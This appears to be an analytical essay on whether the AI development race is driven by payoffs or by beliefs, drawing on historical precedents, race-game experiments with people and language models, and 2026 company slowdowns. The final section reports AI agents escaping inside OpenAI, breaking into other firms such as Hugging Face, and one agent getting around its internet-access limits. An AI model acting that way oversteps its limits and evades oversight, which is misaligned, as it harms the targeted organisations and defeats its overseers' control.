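In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One worry was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. Scientists who ignored the request could have made important discoveries first, but no one is known to have seriously violated it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous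 experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules in 1976, though only for laboratories that took federal money. The pressure then rose as several teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. A Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain to satisfy the containment rules. The start-up Genentech won in 1978. It had built its insulin genes chemically, so the restrictions on natural human DNA didn't apply.

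The rules slowed the university teams, which mostly obeyed them, and the teams lost to Genentech, a company that the rules hardly affected. An AI lab that fears unregulated competitors could cite this as a precedent. But Genentech won by choosing a method that avoided the suspected danger, which is what such rules should encourage. The NIH soon relaxed the rules because the feared accidents didn't happen.

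A second norm, against creating babies from edited embryos, has lasted longer. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to alter to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many laboratories had the same tools, and China had guidelines against such births but no specific criminal law. Yet He Jiankui is the only scientist known to have done it, which suggests a strong norm. Scientists may also have had little incentive to do it, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

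Companies are now testing that norm. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. In *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, is an entrepreneur, and professional norms constrain people outside the profession less because they don't depend on its journals, grants or good opinion.

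US law is also an obstacle. In 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. It would be a better test of the norm if a start-up began trials in a country without such a law and its rivals had to decide whether to follow.

### Two groups of medieval traders

Greif, an economist at Stanford, proposes a case in which two groups of merchants differed mainly in their beliefs. *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society* (Greif, 1994) compares the Maghribis, Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean of the eleventh century, with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa. Both groups worked in the same region, with similar ships and goods, and relied on overseas agents who could lie about the price they had got and keep the difference. These agents were tempted to steal, whereas AI developers are tempted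 to rush, but in both cases a person could gain at others' expense and the question was what would prevent it.

Greif's model has two equilibria. In one, a merchant dismisses a dishonest agent, and no other merchant will hire that agent. In the other, the merchant dismisses the agent, but the other merchants ignore the dismissal. The payoffs from trade and theft are the same in both.

Suppose an agent could steal 10 and would earn nothing while out of work. The agent values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Each year, an employed agent has a 10% chance of losing the job through bad luck, and an unemployed one has a 20% chance of finding another. If the job is worth V to the agent, and the prospects of a dismissed thief are worth U, the agent stays honest if

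V ≥ 10 + U.

If nobody hires known thieves, U is 0, so the job has to be worth only 10 and a wage of about 1.3 a year is enough. If merchants ignore an agent's past, U is 64% of V, so the job has to be worth 28 and the wage has to be 2.8 times as high.

Neither group could easily move to the other equilibrium. Where everyone shuns thieves, a merchant who hired one would have to pay extra to keep the thief honest, since someone with no other prospects has less to lose by stealing again. An agent's past doesn't affect the wage where nobody shuns thieves, so merchants there gain nothing by finding out about it.

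Greif thinks the Maghribis were in the first equilibrium and the Genoese in the second. In his book chapter *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, he cites a Tunisian merchant accused of cheating in 1041 or 1042, who complained that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. The Genoese hid their business from one another. The theory also predicts that merchants who shun thieves will prefer to hire other merchants, who have more to lose from a bad reputation. Almost 70% of the Maghribis who appear more than once in the letters Greif studied worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% for Genoese trading families.

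Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They show from the same letters that the Maghribis took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The Maghribis also did business with outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that merchants ever acted as a coalition to punish cheats. Greif maintains in his reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), that private enforcement was particularly important in economies whose courts were ineffective.

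The use of courts doesn't prove that reputation was unimportant, since merchants today rely on both. But it does mean that the two groups might have differed in more than their beliefs. Greif's own account includes another difference, since hundreds of newcomers joined Genoa's trade within a few decades, and gossip works poorly among strangers. The model shows that identical payoffs can support two ways of life, but scholars still dispute whether the Maghribis and the Genoese are an example.

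### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace (2022) makes a broader argument against the inevitability of technology in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which lists technologies that seem valuable but, because of worries about safety or ethics, have advanced much more slowly than they could have. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

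An example on this list counts against the incentive explanation only if someone could have expected to capture substantial value but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This standard comes from the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded. The table applies it to some of Grace's examples.

| Technology | Who stood to gain by going ahead | What besides conscience held them back |
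|---|---|---|
| **Strep A vaccines** | Vaccine makers, though most deaths are in poor countries | A US ban on human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s |
| **Nuclear power** | Utilities, where it was cheaper than coal or gas | Licensing rules and high building costs |
| **Fracking** | Gas companies and many American landowners | Bans in some places, while the United States went ahead |
| **Genetically modified food** | Seed companies and farmers | Approval rules and wary shoppers, especially in Europe |
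| **Human cloning** | A few would-be parents and their clinics | Laws in many countries and a high risk of failure |
| **Geoengineering** | The whole world, with no country gaining most of the benefit | Possible side effects and foreign opposition |
| **Biological weapons** | Armed forces, if the weapons were useful | A treaty, and the danger to the user's own side |

None of these is a clear case of someone giving up a large private gain purely because of a norm. Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, has the largest estimated value, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. But a country that paid for it would share the benefit with everyone else and might be blamed for droughts, so its own incentive to proceed is much smaller than the value to the world.

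Grace's best example may be genetically modified food. Farmers in Europe and America could have planted similar seeds, but European shoppers were more suspicious of the food. That suspicion gave European farmers and supermarkets a financial reason not to grow or sell it. AI companies could face similar pressure if their customers came to distrust companies that develop AI quickly.

The list is better evidence against the cruder idea that anything valuable gets built as soon as it is possible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was delayed because people hadn't recognised its value, not because anyone was restraining it. This illustrates that perceived payoffs can matter more than material ones. The example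 is of little help with AI today, since companies and investors are already convinced that the payoff will be huge.

### Whether the incentives were ever similar

A supporter of the incentive explanation can accept all these histories but argue that these industries faced different incentives than AI developers do. An engineer who rushes can lose a licence, an aircraft maker can lose its certificate, and a nuclear operator can lose permission to run its plant. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have also had to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. If rushing is unprofitable in these industries, their caution doesn't show that norms can overcome incentives.

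Many of the rules also followed disasters. INPO was created in response to Three Mile Island, and the US Navy set up its submarine safety programme within two months of losing the USS *Thresher* and everyone aboard in 1963. Trout notes that older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better. AI companies are young and have not had one, and the worst accident people fear from AI might leave no survivors to learn from it.

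The reply is that people who already thought haste was wrong created these payoffs by writing the codes, founding the inspectorates and lobbying for the laws. Asilomar is the clearest example, because the norm came before the government's rules. The nuclear utilities also gave INPO power over themselves, although a presidential commission had just told them to police their own industry and they had good reason to fear stricter regulation if they didn't.

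Institutions also depend on norms. Boeing's certification system was a legal requirement, but it relied on employees willing to report problems. Norms without an outside authority have a poor record too. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, and in 2008 the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

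The reply shows that norms can change incentives over time. But according to the belief explanation, an industry with AI's present payoffs would slow down if its beliefs alone changed, and the reply doesn't show that. Only the geneticists' case comes close, and they were giving up scientific credit for a limited time, while AI companies would be giving up a market worth trillions of dollars.

The AI industry shares some of the conditions that produced INPO. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry, so each developer has a selfish interest in its rivals' safety. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, might grow into something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about adapting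 the nuclear industry's rules to AI. However, AI companies compete much more directly than the utilities did, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see secrets worth billions. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the head of the US offshore drilling regulator similarly warned that oil companies might resist an INPO for drilling if inspections could reveal their confidential technology to one another.

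| Case | Where the comparison with AI holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural engineers** | Clients reward speed, and the public bears much of the risk | Engineers understand how buildings fail and need a licence to practise |
| **Aircraft makers** | A few companies compete closely, and one rival's launch can make another hurry | Regulators must approve each design, and crashes are visible and traceable |
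| **Nuclear operators** | One company's accident would damage all of them | The utilities of 1979 rarely competed, and the NRC could shut their plants |
| **Geneticists** | Researchers feared a danger that nobody had yet seen, and outsiders could ignore their norms | The first pause was short, and the commercial prize was much smaller |
| **Maghribi and Genoese traders** | What each person expects of the others can determine how everyone behaves | The temptation was theft, a cheat harmed one merchant at a time, and the evidence is disputed |

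## Experiments with race games

An experimenter can give two groups in a laboratory identical payoffs, which two industries never have. The experimenter decides what each outcome is worth, pays players accordingly, and can then change only the payoffs or only what players expect of each other. The drawback is that the players are usually students or strangers online, competing for a few pounds.

### A technology race between strangers

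Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. A safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points in that round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

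From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner, unlike a player who finished behind, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

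Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded their main hypotheses. They expected safer play at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they made unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. At both levels of risk, 56% of moves from the second round on were unsafe.

The researchers then added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the lower risk may not be the cause. The 10% group played months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

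Because the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. An unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. People who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

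The rival's move had a weaker effect in the statistical model chosen in advance. For players whose own last move had been safe, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The planned model gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, so it mostly measures changes within a pair. That may hide some real influence. The software matched people at random, so partners who ended up behaving alike had probably affected each other.

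The paper offers only thin evidence for the claim in its title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' opening moves. Among players who had just played unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

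We would expect people to copy a rival in a trust dilemma, but players also commonly do this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas to punish and reward each other. The pattern therefore shows that people respond to their rivals, but not which game they thought they were playing. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competition makes unsafe development attractive, but their experiment had no group that played without a rival. They therefore did not observe whether people went faster than they would have alone, which is what defines racing.

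### What the payoffs recommended

Players made unsafe moves more than half the time, even when always playing unsafe meant a 90% chance of losing any win. This supports the incentive explanation only if unsafe play was still in a player's interest.

If both players are always safe, each expects 59 points, which is half the prize (50) plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. If both are always unsafe, each expects 50 + 18 = 68 points before the risk of a setback, and 68 × (1 − risk) once it is included. The table adds the two cases where the players differ, calculated with the formulas in the paper.

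| One player's expected points | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always unsafe against a safe rival** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Always safe against an unsafe rival** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10% risk, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, but two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, so these two versions of the game are trust dilemmas.

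The two trust dilemmas require very different amounts of trust. At 60% risk, a player should choose safety only if the rival is more than 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% risk a 3% chance is enough. If players had worked this out, unsafe play would have been much less common at 90% risk, but it was no less common.

However, players could change their minds during the race, which makes unsafe moves more attractive. Suppose a nine-round race has a maximum risk of 90% and your rival always plays safe. One unsafe move puts you half a step ahead, which wins the whole prize, and your risk of a setback is only 10%. Your expected total is about 99 points, compared with 59 if you stay safe. Unconditional safety is never stable, because a rival can exploit it at little risk.

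Fernández Domingos and Han checked what happens if players can also copy the rival's last move, starting either safe or unsafe. At 10% and 60% risk, only the strategies that start unsafe are stable. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, that strategy loses the race by half a step. But it scores about 17 points with no risk of a setback, whereas an unsafe player who ties with the rival can expect only about 7 at this level of risk.

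Some of the unsafe play at 90% may therefore have been sensible, since a player who expected to finish behind could take the higher payments without risk. But unsafe moves are faster, so the winner of any race must have made more of them than the loser. Most of the unsafe moves at 90% therefore came from players who won or tied, and this explanation doesn't apply to them because they were risking everything they had earned.

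At 60% risk, the frequent unsafe play fits the incentive explanation, because it was the stable choice once players could copy each other, but it also fits a belief that the rival would play unsafe. At 90%, two well-informed players had good reason to play safe, so their payoffs can't explain why they didn't. They may have expected the worst of their rivals, or they may not have worked out the odds for a prize of £2. Choosing at random would produce unsafe play half the time, which isn't far from 56%. The strategic model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to the data works best when it includes a lot of randomness in players' choices. The researchers asked players after the game what they had expected of their competitor, but didn't use the answers in their analysis.

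### The same race with language models

The same two researchers helped repeat the experiment with AI language models in place of people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven models the same rules and payoffs. The rate of unsafe play in the first five rounds was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The rate for people was 56%.

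The table compares how unsafe play changed with the maximum risk. The first row gives the rates a model predicts when successful strategies spread strongly through a population.

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction from payoffs** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **People (from round two)** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
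| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more sharply than any of these, playing unsafe on almost every move at 10% and almost never at 90%. This is close to the payoff-maximizing strategy at those two levels. GPT-5-nano played safe at every level, even at 10%, where doing so lowered its score.

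Seven players with identical payoffs behaved very differently, but this is weaker evidence against the incentive explanation than it first appears, because a model that plays unsafe may have misread the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, most of which are the smaller, cheaper versions their makers offer.

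Pham and colleagues also changed the description of the person in charge of each company from very cautious to very fond of risk. With the payoffs unchanged, this raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the taste for risk they had shown in the gambling task had almost no relation to how they played. The comparison is weak evidence about company culture, because a model that reads a description of a risk-loving executive is probably following an instruction, while an actual executive can have a temperament and still respond to the situation.

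Retelling the game as a different story also changed Qwen's behaviour. It never played unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the story affected Qwen's choices only when P meant safe. Since the letters have no bearing on the game, the effect looks like a quirk of the model rather than a change in its prediction of how its rival would play.

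Races with three, four and five players gave little support to theories that more competitors mean more haste. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of competition.

### Role-players who nearly always race

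Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about AI development whose players have included people with more relevant knowledge. Usually 8 to 12 people divide into four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose what to research and what other actions to take, such as poaching staff, spying or negotiating a treaty, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

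*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

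In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose not to. Teams in a trust dilemma would have complied if they trusted each other, so either the game made cheating worthwhile or the teams lacked that trust. The facilitators' recollections don't show which.

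The rules of the game already suggest a race, so these results do not clearly favour the incentive explanation, even though different people kept racing under the same rules. Each team has conditions for victory, and the game deals with what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "conditions resembling a race to advanced AI". Its designers wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they deliberately made the technology advance faster than they expected in reality. The paper reports what three of these designers remember from facilitating the games, and it has written records for only 17 of the 43.

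The game is more useful as evidence of what people expect AI companies to do. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies. Such people apparently think that playing a company realistically means hurrying. Players acting as China, most of them from Europe or the United States, tended to put safety first, and facilitators thought they were at least as careful as the team playing the American government. This doesn't show how China would behave, but it does show that people asked to think as Chinese leaders didn't automatically play the reckless rival of the race narrative.

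Some games avoided bad outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the best outcomes usually came when governments cooperated, and that pausing before developing the most advanced AI often helped. The rules therefore allowed cooperation, but the facilitators found it rare and hard to sustain.

### Changing only the name of the game

None of these experiments changed what people believed about a rival while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists and economists have come closer by changing only the name of a prisoner's dilemma.

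In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. The money at stake was the same, but about a third of the students cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, also found that the name had a large effect.

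People who knew the players could not predict which of them would cooperate, and they expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. The result mainly supports one part of the belief explanation, that people's shared ideas about what kind of situation they are in can outweigh their individual characters. If that is also true of AI companies, replacing an ambitious chief executive with a careful one might change less than getting everyone to stop treating the field as a contest.

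A name could work by changing what people want, perhaps because the word "community" makes them feel generous, or by changing what they expect from the other player. Expectations shouldn't matter in a true prisoner's dilemma, but they can matter when players care about more than money. Suppose a player in the earlier game for two labs would feel so guilty about exploiting a restrained partner that hurrying alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Hurrying is then worth 2 whatever the partner does. Holding back is worth 3 if the partner does the same and 1 if not, or 1 + 2p on average, where p is the chance that the partner holds back. This player should hold back if p is above 50%. A name that raises p from 40% to 60% would change the decision without changing the money or the player's sense of guilt.

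In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name makes players more generous or changes what they expect from each other. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more if the game was called the Community Game than if it was called the Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when only one player controlled their own choice, and also when the players moved in turn, so that the second could see what the first had done. If the name made people more generous, it should have had an effect in all three versions. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name works by changing what each player expects the other to do, which matters only when the other player has a free choice that nobody can yet see.

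Experiments with the dictator game provide a further check on the expectation account. One person divides some money and the other has no say, so the divider doesn't have to guess what the other will do. The survey of earlier work in *Investigating Dishonesty* describes one study in which the wording didn't change how people divided the money, as the expectation account predicts. It also describes another in which calling the division a tax did have an effect, so wording may sometimes change what people want as well. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measured both preferences and beliefs and found that each helped to predict cooperation, though its results on the effect of wording were mixed.

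A game's name doesn't always change behavior in the same direction. In the repeated game reported in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared after controlling for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. The effect was therefore still linked to beliefs, even though it went in the opposite direction. A friendlier name for the AI race might not make companies more careful, because the effect would depend on what the name led each company to expect of its rivals.

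*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when they thought a game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining". Many people who talk about an AI race with China are describing a situation with elements of both.

These findings also suggest that wording may have affected how people played the technology race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. The instructions told every player that they were in a "technological race", which may have led them to expect an aggressive rival. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" could have had the opposite effect, since they are not neutral and *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people cooperate more when the choices have moral names. A version with the same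 payoffs and no mention of a race would show how much of the unsafe play came from describing the game as one.

### How far players resemble companies

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that prizes of around £2 are too small to show how companies building data centres would behave. Larger prizes may change behaviour less than expected. In 117 plays of a similar game on an American television show, where pairs could lose thousands of dollars by failing to cooperate, the amount at stake had no significant effect on their choices. But the amounts were tiny compared with an AI company's revenue, and the contestants made only one decision.

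The pilots' behavior is some evidence that the effect of a name isn't confined to students. Companies differ from both groups, though, because they decide slowly and collectively, with lawyers and analysts to work out the consequences. A company would probably have noticed that unsafe play at 90% risk was a terrible bet. Material payoffs may therefore affect companies more than they affected the online players, who hardly responded to a large change in risk. Companies that choose badly can also lose their funding and close, whereas players who lose in an experiment are still paid a fee.

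Other differences leave more room for beliefs to influence the real race. The online players knew the exact size of the prize and the risk, so they had to guess only what their rival would do. AI companies have to guess all three. They can also talk to each other, which the online players could not, and their staff move between them. Expectations and norms can spread through such contacts over several years, which a twenty-minute experiment can't reproduce.

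The online race also put only the winner in danger, so a player could avoid the risk by coming second. Players could not do this if a disaster would harm everyone, so these results may understate the temptation to hurry in that case.

Ellingsen and colleagues' result suggests that the race narrative could matter most for decisions that rival AI companies can't see. The name of the game made no difference to players who moved in turn, and companies releasing products are much like those players, because they see each other's products soon after release. But they can't see what their rivals are training or how much testing they have skipped. Those choices resemble simultaneous moves, where a shared story about a race has the most influence on what each company expects of the others.

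## What AI companies did in 2026 when they proposed to slow down

In 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they favoured slowing AI development if their rivals did the same. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps that required more sacrifice, such as stopping some training or withholding a finished model from customers. The table lists the main cases.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason the company gave |
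|---|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer | A breach by its AI agents, and a new model's hacking ability |
| **By late September** | Anthropic | Training it considered non-essential | Models that reached real systems during tests |
| **Late September** | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got around its limits on internet access |
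| **28 September** | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The risk of unauthorised behaviour |
| **November to January** | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Every delay except the last followed an accident or a worrying test result at the company that slowed down. A company has selfish reasons to fix its own faults, whatever it expects its rivals to do, so most of these delays are weaker evidence about what drives the race than they seem.

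### Promises before the summer

Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January in which Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Nobody was offering such a pause, so neither man had to act on his answer.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had promised to pause training if those safeguards fell behind, even if other developers did not pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

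A company in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma could refuse to stop alone and still support a joint pause, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would have to enforce the pause. Amodei said in January that enforcement was the difficulty, which sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic gave its rivals less cause to expect restraint when it dropped the promise.

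The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help but did not commit its more than a thousand signers to any action. In a comment, signer Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and that survival required coordination. Schulman, another signer, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved. Both wrote as if their employers would slow down alongside other companies, but few of the signers decide how fast a company moves.

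### OpenAI stops and Anthropic carries on

The summer's accidents gave AI companies new information about the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May. In July, agents broke into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August outside investigators showed that the episode was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

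In a separate warning on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, meaning it could attack well-defended targets on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as was a significant amount of other work. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covered. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to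 frontier research".

Anthropic didn't follow. Days earlier, it had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI had slowed down and its closest rival had carried on. The incentive explanation predicts this, but it was a poor test of that explanation because OpenAI was repairing its own defences and hadn't asked anyone else to slow down. Its rival could carry on without the two companies being in a prisoner's dilemma.

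OpenAI's behaviour also fits self-interest, because the breach put it at risk of lawsuits and of losing customers. The Next Web quotes Altman saying that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", though he still expected to release new models soon. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

### Three endorsements in a day

On 11 September, the press reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power. Demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power loses less from a pause, because it can use some of the chips freed by the pause to serve customers. Altman may not have been thinking of this,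 but it makes his interest in a pause weaker evidence of fear.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

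Altman, Hassabis and Musk all responded favourably that day. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right".

This is how leaders in a trust dilemma might behave after learning that the danger was greater than they had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rise in the danger can make restraint possible for two companies when only racing was stable before. The commercial prize had not shrunk, and Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters. If the companies had then slowed down a great deal, the most likely reason would have been new beliefs about the danger.

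But a company that is ahead also has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. Suppose a rival needs three months to reach the point where the leading lab is now. If both halve their speed, the rival needs six months, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

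Protecting a lead doesn't explain Musk's support for a slowdown, because his company wasn't among the three leaders and a slowdown would have made catching up harder. Still, he hadn't agreed to anything specific. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far any of the companies would go.

Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A company that only wanted to sound responsible would have reason to avoid this, since the evaluators could reveal that it was moving faster than it claimed.

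Karpf doubts that the evaluators working inside Anthropic would be independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators well, they depend on the company. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

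He grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale of shares, and that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Rules that benefit Anthropic can also be good for the public, but supporting them is no sacrifice for the company. Karpf's objection about the evaluators matters more for the race, because rivals can't rely on inspectors they suspect of belonging to the company being inspected.

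### Whether the law stands in the way

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs believe the coordination began with the July statement and that the public responses of 12 September were the main act. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

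Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to cover certain conversations about safety.

The threat of such lawsuits lowers the payoff from agreed restraint but not from racing. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a company that values mutual restraint at 3 should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If expected legal costs lower that value by half a point, the threshold rises to 67%. If they lower it by more than a full point, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

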